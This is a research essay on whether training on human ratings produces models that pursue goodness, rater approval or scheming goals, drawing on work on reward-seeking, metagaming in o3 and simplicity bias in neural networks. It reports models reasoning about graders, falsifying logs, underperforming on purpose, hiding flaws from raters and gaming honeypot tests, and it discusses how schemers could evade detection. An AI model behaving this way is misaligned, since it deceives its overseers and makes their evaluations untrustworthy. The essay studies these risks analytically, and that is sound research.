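At an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 0.29 bits per label, so the goodness target loses its lead after 9,000 / 0.286, or roughly 31,000, labels. After that, the odds in favour of approval double every three or four labels. At an error rate of 1%, it comes to 0.081 bits per label, and the lead lasts for about 111,000 labels. Making errors five times rarer extends the lead only three and a half times, because a rarer error takes more bits to encode.

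The size of the lead matters just as much. A chat assistant's world model already includes people like its raters, so approval may need only a slightly longer pointer than goodness. A lead of 10 bits would disappear after 35 labels. If approval has the shorter description, as in Christiano's example, predictable errors in the ratings add to its lead.

### Errors that a rater model can't predict

When a rater clicks the wrong button at random, a model of the rater can't predict which labels will be wrong. Both targets then lose the same number of bits, and the loss cancels out of the odds. The rater model's advantage in fit is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about errors, which equals H(e) minus the average entropy that remains after its prediction. In every row of the table, 5% of the labels are wrong.

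| What the rater model can predict | Bits per label that goodness loses to approval | Labels that cancel 9,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which labels are wrong | 0.286 | 31,000 |
| That all errors fall on a certain tenth of the questions, where half the labels are wrong | 0.186 | 48,000 |
| That a quarter of the labels are wrong on a certain tenth of the questions, with other errors scattered | 0.040 | 222,000 |
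| Only the overall error rate | 0 | Never |

Errors from careless raters give the approval target less of an advantage than errors from careful raters who share a blind spot. Collecting more labels averages out the careless errors but makes the shared blind spot easier for the model to learn.

### Wentworth's window

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hopes that training will draw on a system's existing concept of human values. This requires data that is good enough to indicate those values but too poor to reveal how people collected it. The crossover calculation gives a rough estimate of how wide that range of data quality is.

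There must be enough labels to distinguish goodness from irrelevant targets. Suppose goodness takes 50 bits more to specify than an irrelevant target that predicts the labels no better than chance. The irrelevant target loses 1 bit per label and goodness loses 0.29, so goodness makes up the 50 bits after about 70 labels. From then until 31,000 labels, goodness has the lowest total of description length and loss on the labels. After that, the approval target's total is lower.

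Random noise widens the window in which goodness leads. If a fifth of the labels also flip at random, goodness overtakes the irrelevant target at about 225 labels, roughly three times as many as before. Approval overtakes goodness only at about 160,000 labels, roughly five times as many as before, because the noise makes the pattern in the raters' mistakes harder to detect. This supports Wentworth's surprising suggestion that very noisy data might help.

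A commenter on *Alignment By Default* uses learning theory to explain the lower edge. The number of labels a system needs depends on how complex the target is relative to what it has already learned from unlabelled data. A good world model therefore reduces the number of ratings needed to identify human values, but never to zero.

Wentworth allows that there may be no window. He expects most training objectives to be so flawed that even a little data distinguishes them from human values. Developers might find a better objective by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. They would then be acting as raters themselves, and Wentworth expects the main failure to be a system optimised to look as if it works.

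More capable models could narrow the window in two ways. First, if the world model already contains most of what is needed to predict the raters, the 9,000-bit lead shrinks. With the original labels, a lead of 200 bits would disappear after about 700 labels, and a lead of 20 bits after about 70. At 70 labels, goodness has only just overtaken the irrelevant target. Second, a better model of people would find patterns in errors that had looked random, which would move the case up the table.

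Better ratings would widen the window. If raters had tools that cut their predictable errors to 0.1%, a 9,000-bit lead would last for about 789,000 labels. But developers also train more capable models on harder tasks, where raters miss more. On balance I expect the window to narrow, because models develop a better model of people as they become more capable, while better ratings require separate work.

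### Where reinforcement learning departs from the calculation

The calculation applies most directly to the reward model, which developers train to predict raters' choices. Even there, it assumes that training follows the simplicity prior. The assistant usually learns from the reward model's scores rather than by predicting raters' choices.

Reinforcement learning responds to differences in score. In the banking example, a warning lowers the score slightly, so training discourages it only slightly. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a target that gives the rater's choice a probability of 5% loses 4.32 bits, however little the rater cared about the difference.

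The number of scored replies can also overstate how much evidence there is about the raters. If developers train a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and use it to score a million replies, those scores add a great deal of information about the reward model but none about the raters. Because the reward model always gives the same reply the same score, random errors by the raters can become consistent errors in the reward model, which the assistant could learn to exploit.

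Bayesian updating compares every target with every label, including targets that the model has never acted on. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces, so it does not reinforce even the target that would earn the highest score unless the model sometimes acts on it.

### Selection pressure and the prior

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, separates fit from prior without requiring training to follow Bayes' rule. It replaces fit with the fitness of a cognitive pattern, which is a computation that influences the network's behaviour. A pattern's fitness is how much the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it.

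To estimate fitness, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that aims only to write correct code does well, but it could get a higher reward by also passing incorrect tests and pleasing the reward model. So if the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended is not the fittest one.

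Three kinds of motivation reach maximum fitness in this graph. A fitness-seeker aims at being selected, or at something that directly causes it, such as reward. A schemer wants to be selected only as a means to some other goal. A kludge is a collection of narrower motivations that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. All three behave identically in training, so which one is selected depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include simplicity, speed and what the network learned in pre-training.

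They expect the motivation that training produces to resemble a sample from a Bayesian posterior rather than the motivation with the highest fitness. Training can still select an intended motivation that earns slightly less reward if the prior strongly favours it. Some of these priors weaken with more training. For example, the tendency to imitate pre-training text should matter less after a long period of reinforcement learning. Others may persist however long training lasts.

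Developers also influence selection by testing models and discarding or retraining some of them. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward now will accept, even though this reveals its motivation. Such testing lowers the fitness of the approval target, an effect that the count of rater errors doesn't include. But it may also favour motivations that are better at avoiding detection.

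### One goal for every task, or many habits

Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in 2026, argues that reward-seeking is simple because one goal covers every task. Because the same pattern applies everywhere, training may also reinforce it everywhere. He extends the argument to other fitness-seekers, which might aim at the future reward following a single action, or at being deployed. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs an extra rule to seek reward only while this serves its long-term aim. If the exception never comes up in training, the model may lose the extra rule and become a fitness-seeker.

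For models trained on human ratings, a reward-seeker roughly corresponds to the approval target. Whether the reward-seeker also has the shorter description depends on how many habits it replaces. Suppose all the predictable rater errors in the earlier example come from 20 kinds of mistake, each affecting 0.25% of labels. A habit such as "don't mention flaws that the tests can't reproduce" takes 60 bits to describe. Adding 20 such habits to the goodness target takes 1,200 bits, and the result predicts the labels as well as the detailed rater model, which takes 9,000 bits. After about 4,200 labels, the better predictions have saved the 1,200 bits that the habits add.

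With these invented figures, the general rater model has the shorter description only when there are more than 150 kinds of mistake. But if the world model already contains the raters and approval needs a pointer only 60 bits longer, two kinds of mistake are enough. Mallen's argument is therefore strongest when training is varied and predicting the grader adds little description length. After training, a model with 20 habits would still report a new kind of flaw, whereas a model with the approval target would hide it if raters disliked hearing about it.

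Mallen and Shlegeris also give reasons to expect narrow habits. Developers may use only a few kinds of reward, so one motivation for each could be enough. Habits are also faster, because the model can act without working out what the grader wants. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model from Anthropic that exploited grading flaws in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. Their main reason to expect a more general motivation is that a model with only narrow habits does badly on unfamiliar tasks. If a general motivation gets more reward on those tasks, training will strengthen it. They compare this to language modelling, where training on each passage teaches a network about that passage but also reinforces general knowledge that helps with the others.

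Training models on tasks with many scoring flaws won't necessarily produce reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means exploiting such flaws. A model might reward-hack by following a narrow rule, such as marking every difficult test as skipped, without representing a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker would behave well wherever it expected the grader to reward good behaviour.

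It can be hard to tell a habit from a goal even in a finished model. In a dispute included in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Opus acts on an overpowering urge, because it is almost impossible to get the model to draw the conclusions that would follow from a goal of satisfying the user or even fooling a judge. One of the researchers who changed o3's beliefs about its grader replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The researchers' results support this reply for the o3 snapshots, because changing a belief should have little effect on an urge that doesn't depend on it. The results don't settle the question for other models or tasks.

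Mallen mentions another possibility that doesn't fit neatly under either goodness or approval. A model might still aim to help the user, but training may have taught it that users want whatever earns reward. It would behave almost like a reward-seeker until someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small set of equations to ask when reward-seeking will overtake local habits. It assumes that each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't. Let p be the share of attempts that do, r their average reward and l the average reward of the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is then

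J = p × r + (1 − p) × l

Training raises p whenever r is greater than l. It also improves each skill in proportion to how many attempts use it, and both skills can eventually reach a perfect score.

Suppose a fraction p = 0.001 of attempts include reasoning about reward. These attempts earn r = 0.8 on average, while the others, which rely on the local skill, earn l = 0.5. If each quantity is expressed by its log odds, gradient ascent pushes p up with a strength of p(1 − p)(r − l), or about 0.0003, and l with a strength of (1 − p) × l(1 − l), or about 0.25. If both learn at the same basic rate, the push on the local skill is more than 800 times as strong. By the time reasoning about reward has become noticeably more common, it may no longer have an advantage.

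On a single task, a rare tendency to reason about reward wins only if it starts with an advantage that local skill doesn't close too quickly, or if its own skill improves fast enough to overtake local skill.

Transfer between tasks changes the balance. Suppose that any increase in how often the model reasons about reward on one task carries over fully to every other task, while local skills don't transfer at all. With 1,000 similar tasks, the pushes on p add up to about 0.3, slightly more than the 0.25 on each local skill. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided reward-seeking transfers well enough. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying difficulty and similarity gave the same qualitative result, assuming that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

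The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs to win. On logarithmic scales, the required number of tasks plotted against the starting frequency is nearly a straight line, so each halving of the frequency (one extra bit in −log₂ p) multiplies the required number by a roughly constant factor. In the crossover calculation, each extra bit takes only three or four more labels to overcome. Bayes' rule would overcome a 9,000-bit handicap after 31,000 labels, but training in the toy model could not realistically overcome it, because the model would almost never produce the behaviour that training needs to reinforce.

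Reward-seeking and local skills can both reach a perfect score, so a pure simplicity prior should favour whichever has the shorter description, regardless of starting frequency or learning speed. Varied training would still favour a general goal, because each new task would add another local skill to the competing description. Making the local skills faster to learn, without changing their final description or performance, should make no difference under this prior, but it could decide the outcome in the toy model.

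A commenter on *Physics of RL* wants to add a penalty for each skill to its model. If reward-seeking performed as well as hundreds of local skills with a lower total penalty, training should reach it however rare it was at the start. If it worked only by using those local skills, the extra machinery would be wasted. The penalty would bring a simplicity prior into the model, and whether real training has one is an empirical question. The commenter also notes that arithmetic transfers well too, so this isn't specific to reward-seeking.

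The toy model also assumes that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, although a real answer could combine both. It further assumes that when a language model gets better at a task without reasoning about reward, the improvement doesn't carry over to attempts where it does reason about reward. *Physics of RL* says this second assumption is probably unrealistic, and that a better version would make reward-seeking easier to reach. It proposes testing the theory on small language models with known differences in skill, by first raising their starting rate of reward-seeking and then training them on one task or many.

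*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, also emphasises the starting point. It describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategies a model tries early can determine which solution it learns. This could favour a persona that pre-training made common, even if another target would eventually fit the ratings better.

### Reasoning about graders in recent models

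Models trained in 2025 and 2026 sometimes reason about how someone will score them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, on OpenAI's alignment blog, call this metagaming when the feedback or oversight is outside the task's scenario. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they track it in o3's written reasoning during the same kind of capabilities training that Højmark and colleagues studied. It became more common in tests of both alignment and capability. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

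The model also searched more often for a grader in its working environment. In one case, it reasoned about which answers to a safety survey would maximise its final reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a user asked for an odd number but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

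A model may reason about a grader without having the approval target, because it may then ignore the grader. It may also act on what it expects the grader to reward without writing this down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32% of o3 transcripts, but final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about the grader. Beliefs about the grader also affected more than broken promises. In the log test, their effect was again small early in training and large later.

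Later training had mixed effects on what o3 wrote. The table compares the late snapshot from capabilities training with the model that OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming to avoid losing capabilities | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for being honest or had only stopped writing about graders. These tests were chosen to study misbehaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. In a sample of production ChatGPT traffic, about 0.03% of the assistant's turns showed confirmed metagaming.

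Evidence from models' internal activity supports the view that they can respond to graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, though it may have been only one of many influences.

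This reasoning remains an issue in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on verbalised metagaming and oversight gaming. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical response, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed almost every time in a honeypot test, which gives a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. When a model thinks about grading in nearly every run, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it would act if it expected no grader.

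The rise during o3's training fits the toy model's prediction that a general strategy can spread across tasks. The result doesn't test the prediction about task variety, because the researchers followed one training run rather than comparing runs with different numbers of tasks.

### Rewards that training never finds

Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without using reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. If a model would produce a certain hack once in a billion replies, a run with ten million replies has about a 1% chance of including it. The hack would score well under the approval target, but training can't reward a reply the model never gives.

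A model penalised for a crude hack early in training may stop trying anything similar, including a subtler version that would have gone unnoticed. In the part of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low while reasoning about reward became more common. Training therefore doesn't always reach the target that best fits the ratings, and a model can keep behaving as developers intended on tasks where misbehaviour would earn more reward.

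This protection depends on hacks being hard to find by chance. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that explicit reasoning about reward may lead models to try more effective strategies. By reasoning about what the grader checks, a model might find a hack in a few attempts, even if random variation would have missed it in millions. In the banking example, the model wouldn't need to search, because an assistant may already leave out a warning by accident.

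## Checking whether neural networks prefer short descriptions

The figure of 31,000 labels depended on a learner that starts out favouring shorter descriptions by a factor of two per bit. SGD has no rule that measures description length, so if networks behave as though they had this preference, it has to come from how they are built or from how training moves through their parameters. Much of the evidence comes from untrained networks.

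### From random parameters to functions

A network's parameters determine a function, the output it gives for every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the parameters to the function it produces. Many settings produce the same function. For instance, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the outputs. So if someone picks all the parameters at random, some functions can come up far more often than others. The probability P(f) of getting function f this way can serve as the prior in the odds formula, and researchers can measure it by counting if the network is small enough.

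Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one on/off output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. Instead, the function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the most common one came up about once in 89 samples. If this pattern holds for all the functions, the most likely is 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the least.

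The common functions were also simple. Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the researchers used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on a standard compression method. It is calculated by reading the list from left to right and counting the new patterns, so a list of zeros scores low and a list of coin flips scores high. Every high-probability function had a low score. Functions that could be written as smaller logical formulas also tended to be more probable, so the result doesn't depend on one measure. In a larger test, the researchers gave a four-layer image network random parameters and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. They measured the complexity of each labelling by the share of photographs whose label would change if the image were altered slightly. Again, the simpler labellings were more probable.

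### The complexity bound

The experiment tested a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived for a wide range of systems, including RNA folding and a model of financial trading. It applies to any computable map from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are functions. The argument has three steps:

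1. Given the map, a short program can run through every input and work out the probability P(x) of each output x.
2. The program can then assign each output a code of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short codes.
3. The code is a description of x, and the shortest description of x given the map can't be longer than that, apart from a constant c for the program itself.

Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | map) + c). If the map is much simpler than its outputs, knowing the map hardly helps in describing x, and K(x | map) is close to K(x). Replacing K with a measurable stand-in K̃, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, gives the form that researchers test:

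P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. Dingle and colleagues find that a is typically within a factor of ten of 1. If a is 1, a difference of ten bits makes one bound 1,024 times the other, but if a is 0.1, it makes one bound only twice the other.

The bound implies that common outputs are simple, but it allows simple outputs to be rare, so it can't show that training is likely to find a particular simple goal. It also doesn't show that a map is biased, only that any strong bias favours simple outputs. The bound also requires the map to be simple. Dingle and colleagues tested a map built from a 32-by-32 table of random numbers, where fewer than 0.1% of the outputs took up over half of the inputs, yet the common outputs were no simpler than the others. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, nobody has yet determined which systems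 show a bias towards simple outputs.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bias exists for one very simple network, a perceptron that adds up the weights of whichever inputs are on and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. Let t be the number of input combinations for which it outputs 1. With n inputs and random weights, t is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1, because there are 2^n equally likely ways to choose which weights are negative, and each gives a different t. With seven inputs, each value of t has a chance of 1 in 128. Only one function has t = 0, so it has the whole 1 in 128. Seven functions have t = 1, so each has a chance of 1 in 896 on average. Many more functions share the 1 in 128 for each value near the middle.

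The proof therefore shows a preference for lopsided functions, which give the same output for nearly every input. Lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity, because "output 1 when the first input is on" is about as simple as a function can be, yet it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs.

### Whether training keeps the preference

Developers train networks instead of drawing parameters at random until a network fits the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether the two procedures find the same functions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and repeated this a million times from different random starting parameters. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled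 in about 10^30 ways. Random sampling would almost never fit 10,000 images, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of infinitely wide networks.

The same few dozen labellings made up 90% of the probability under both procedures. For these labellings, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. The networks that SGD produced made slightly more errors on the test images, 1.88% against 1.61%. Results were broadly similar for clothing images and film reviews, and changing the optimiser or its settings had small but measurable effects.

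This is good evidence that SGD gets much of its preference from the parameter-function map, at least in networks of this kind. A factor of ten is 3.3 bits, which hardly matters when labellings differ in probability by many orders of magnitude. But simplicity arguments about assistants may depend on a gap of four bits between two pointers.

In this early work, nobody could change the preference much, so some other property of the networks could have been responsible for their success. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied the preference by changing the range from which the networks' random weights were drawn. The study again used functions of seven on/off inputs, with networks of ten layers of 40 neurons. Each neuron passed its total input through tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. With tanh, a wider range of weights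 weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers measured this with 100 million random samples per setting, then trained networks on half of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other half.

The networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weak one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2^64 functions consistent with the training half did no better than chance.

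Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. That still wasn't enough to offset the larger number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together 2^10, or about 1,000, times as probable as those of complexity 20.

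Mingard and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained larger networks on up to 5,000 images of digits or everyday objects, though these networks were too big for the full calculation. They don't extend the conclusion to models like GPT-4, and they think biases from the optimiser likely contributed much to the recent progress of such models.

### Networks without the preference

Other architectures can lose the preference altogether. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, analysed infinitely wide networks by splitting their functions into components by how many inputs each combines. A simple component checks one input, while the most complex checks whether an odd number of all the inputs are on. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, simple components mostly dominate.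 But deep networks with an S-shaped activation and large random weights can compute functions that look like white noise. In general, Yang and Salman could prove only that more complex components never get more weight than less complex ones, so all of them could get the same weight.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how individual design choices affect random networks. Their three measures of complexity, including Lempel-Ziv, largely agreed.

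| Pushes towards simple functions | Makes no difference | Pushes towards complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Number of neurons per layer | Other activations, such as tanh or sine |
| Small weights | Size of the constants added to each neuron's input | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales activations | | Greater depth |
| Residual connections, which let signals skip a layer | | Multiplying activations together, as attention does |

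The transformer, the architecture behind language models, has features from both outer columns. When the team gave GPT-2 random parameters and had it generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, the sequences were fairly repetitive. Replacing the activation function made them more repetitive in some cases and less in others. However, an untrained model's preference for repetitive text is very different from a preference for a short description of honesty.

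One of their experiments resembles the choice between targets, because two rules fit the same training data. Each image had a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the label matched both, so a network could score well using either. Networks built to favour simple functions relied on the colour. Those with a moderate preference for complexity were best at reading the digit, and those with a stronger preference were worse at it. Which rule the networks relied on therefore depended on the activation function and a single scaling factor.

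A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong rule. On harder versions of a modular arithmetic problem, where totals wrap around like hours on a clock, standard ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Teney, Jiang and colleagues later searched for the activation function that gave the best results on each of more than 20 datasets (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, 2025). For classifying images, the best activations were close to the standard ones. For predicting numbers, and for data in tables, they found activations that did better by letting the network learn more complex functions. So a network's success on a task isn't evidence that it found the simplest rule available.

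### Singular learning theory

The experiments above count how often a function comes up. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the counting with geometry. It asks how much of the space of parameters fits the data nearly as well as the best setting in a region. For a large number of examples n, the region's free energy is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

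L is the average loss per example at the best setting, and λ is the learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner gives a region a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

The coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the best shrinks as ε falls. The volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Suppose moving one parameter a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w². To stay within 0.0001 of the best loss, w must be below 0.01, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises only by w⁴, w can go up to 0.1, and λ is 1/4. A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ. In a textbook statistical model with d parameters, where the data determine every one, λ is d/2. Neural networks have many directions in which parameters can move without affecting the output, so their λ is usually much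 lower than d/2.

Like the odds formula, this formula weighs fit against complexity, but its penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data. For example, if one region has λ = 100 and another has λ = 200 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example, the first is favoured up to about 1.4 million examples and the second is favoured beyond that.

λ is closer to what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity than to Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A model of a coin has one parameter, the chance of heads, and λ is 1/2 whether that chance is 0.7 or a number with a million patternless digits. A program that states the second number exactly must be very long, but λ reflects only how finely the data can distinguish one chance from another. Conversely, λ can be large for something a short program can produce, such as a long run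 of random-looking digits, because a network may need thousands of precisely set parameters to reproduce them. λ also depends on the architecture and the data, so the same behaviour can have a different λ in a different network.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, and SGD resembles one only under certain conditions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) finds that SGD would sample parameters as a Bayesian learner would if the noise in its steps were equally strong in every direction, constant throughout training and at the right overall level. Real training noise needn't meet any of these conditions.

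### The counting argument for scheming

Arguments that training will produce schemers often rest on the number of possible goals. Carlsmith suggests that scoring well may be a good way for a model to gain power. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead it to score well, because power helps with almost any long-term ambition. The goals that produce good scores without scheming are much more specific, so training could easily produce a schemer. After weighing this against other considerations, Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and has had standard training on varied, lengthy tasks.

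Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, so by counting, a trained network should fail on new data, but networks don't. In the experiment with seven inputs, only one of the 2^64 functions that fit the training half gets the whole test half right. A learner that treats those functions as equally likely performs at chance on the test half, whereas real networks learned the simple targets well.

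Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how someone divides the possibilities, and nothing about a network determines which division is right. "Accumulate gold" could count as one goal, or as a thousand goals, each with a different deadline. "Be honest" could be split just as finely, by topic or by listener.

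One reply is to count parameter settings or programs instead of functions. This weakens the comparison with overfitting, because functions that fail on new data take up little of the parameter space, even if there are many of them. The reply defends counting as a method, but it doesn't show whether schemers take up more of the space than other models do. Carlsmith thinks the argument is strongest when it makes no claim about simplicity and relies on the intuition that there are many ways to end up with a schemer. He also warns that counting can ignore how strongly training selects against some of the goals being counted.

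Converting a count of goals into a probability requires weighting each goal by the network's actual prior. Suppose goodness takes 14 bits to specify and there are 2^20 scheming goals, about a million, all of which fit the ratings equally well. If each scheming goal takes 40 bits, together they have a prior weight of 2^(−20), and goodness is favoured by 64 to 1. If each takes 30 bits, the same number of goals has a combined weight of 2^(−10), and scheming is favoured by 16 to 1. I think the count alone is therefore very weak evidence, because nobody has measured the weights and a modest change in them reverses the answer.

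### From simple functions to simple goals

Even if training favours simple functions, it may not favour simple goals. The function is the network's whole behaviour, which its goal only partly determines. In the digit experiment, two networks counted as the same function if they labelled the 100 test images identically, whatever went on inside them. By that standard, an assistant with the goodness target and one with the approval target would be the same function on any set of conversations in which they gave the same replies.

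A short goal can also produce behaviour that looks complicated. The rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play fit in a page of code, so perfect chess has low Kolmogorov complexity. But a compression program could barely shorten a list of the best moves. Dingle and colleagues had to exclude maps that produce many outputs of this kind, because measures like Lempel-Ziv overstate their complexity. The behaviour of an assistant that pursues a short goal by careful reasoning may well be another example. If so, experiments that measured simplicity with a compression program don't show that networks favour such behaviour.

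Some measures could favour a target for reasons unrelated to its length. Changing one line of the banking program can introduce the flaw that lets two transfers through. An assistant that reports such flaws has to change its answer completely after that small edit, while one that approves whatever passes the tests doesn't. A network that prefers functions whose outputs change gradually would therefore lean towards approving the code, even if goodness had the shorter pointer.

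The starting point matters as well. Most of these experiments begin with random parameters, while post-training begins with a pretrained model. The complexity bound can be adapted to this case. Let the map take random changes to a pretrained model's parameters and return the resulting function. This map is not simple, because describing it includes describing the pretrained model, so the step that replaced K(x | map) with K(x) fails. What remains is

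P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | pretrained model) + c)

This is encouraging for simplicity arguments because the exponent is now close to added description length, which those arguments rely on. But the bound is still only an upper limit, and it applies to random changes, whereas post-training makes changes that improve a score. The constant c could also be larger than the few bits that separate one pointer from another.

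The experiments also differ from human-feedback training in how closely the network must fit the data. The networks in the experiments had to get every training label right, so only the prior could favor one qualifying function over another. Human ratings contain errors, and an assistant can finish post-training with a score well below the maximum.

### Path dependence

A prior is most useful for prediction when training has low path dependence, meaning that its result depends little on where it starts or the order of the updates. The million runs on handwritten digits are evidence of low path dependence in small image networks, since most of them ended at the same few dozen labellings. Teney and colleagues provide further evidence in *Neural Redshift*. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and began training from parameters that represented a complex one, and training did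 not lead to complex solutions.

Such evidence is harder to get for assistants because developers usually start every post-training run from the same pretrained model. If ten runs with different random seeds all produced the approval target, the cause could be a general preference for that target or something peculiar to the shared pretrained model. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the pretrained model and the order of the training tasks.

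There are also reasons to expect order to matter more for goals than for digit labels. Carlsmith points out that a model can't scheme until it understands that it is being trained. Before then, training will push against a long-term goal whenever it reduces the model's reward. Once the model understands its situation, the same goal gives it a reason to score well. The goal's chance of surviving training therefore depends on when it arose, even if its description length hasn't changed.

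SGD also changes a model in small steps. Turning an honest model into a schemer could eventually raise its score, but SGD can do this only if the intermediate changes raise the score too. A half-formed plan to gain power later may earn no extra reward. SGD could therefore be unable to reach the shortest high-scoring goal from where training starts, even though a longer one is only a few steps away.

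### Limits on serial computation

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program runs, but a transformer produces each token in a forward pass through a fixed stack of layers (12 in the version of GPT-2 that Teney and colleagues tested). Each layer uses results from the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another within a pass. "Scramble this number by a fixed rule a million times" is a short instruction, but if no shortcut exists, 12 layers can't carry it out in one pass. A network's prior therefore can't give such a function as much weight as its short description would suggest.

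Written reasoning relaxes the limit set by the network's depth, because the model can read what it has written and continue from there. Long reasoning can still lower the score if developers penalise length, but that penalty affects how well the model fits the reward, while the depth limit applies whatever the reward is.

The limit affects targets that need extra steps. To answer honestly about the banking code, the assistant has to find the flaw and report it. To aim at approval, it also has to work out whether the rater would notice the flaw and how the rater would react to a warning. A schemer has to consider whether a high score serves its plans and whether to act on them now. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage scheming gets from a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models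 under time pressure. The disadvantage shrinks if the model can do the extra work in parallel, or if it has learned a habit such as never mentioning simultaneous transfers.

### Checks before citing this work

Whether these experiments are evidence about a model's goals depends partly on what they counted as a function. If two models with different goals could have given all the same outputs, the result can't favour either goal. The complexity measure also matters, because a result about Lempel-Ziv complexity or smoothness needs a separate argument before it supports a claim about the length of a pointer.

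Readers can also check whether the network started from random parameters and whether its activation function and weight scale resemble those of the model in question. For claims about trained networks, the useful experiments use training data that fit at least two rules, as the coloured digits did, and then test which rule the network learned. The evidence must also be precise enough to measure the claimed advantage. A study that can estimate a function's probability only to within a factor of ten can't settle a dispute over two or three bits.

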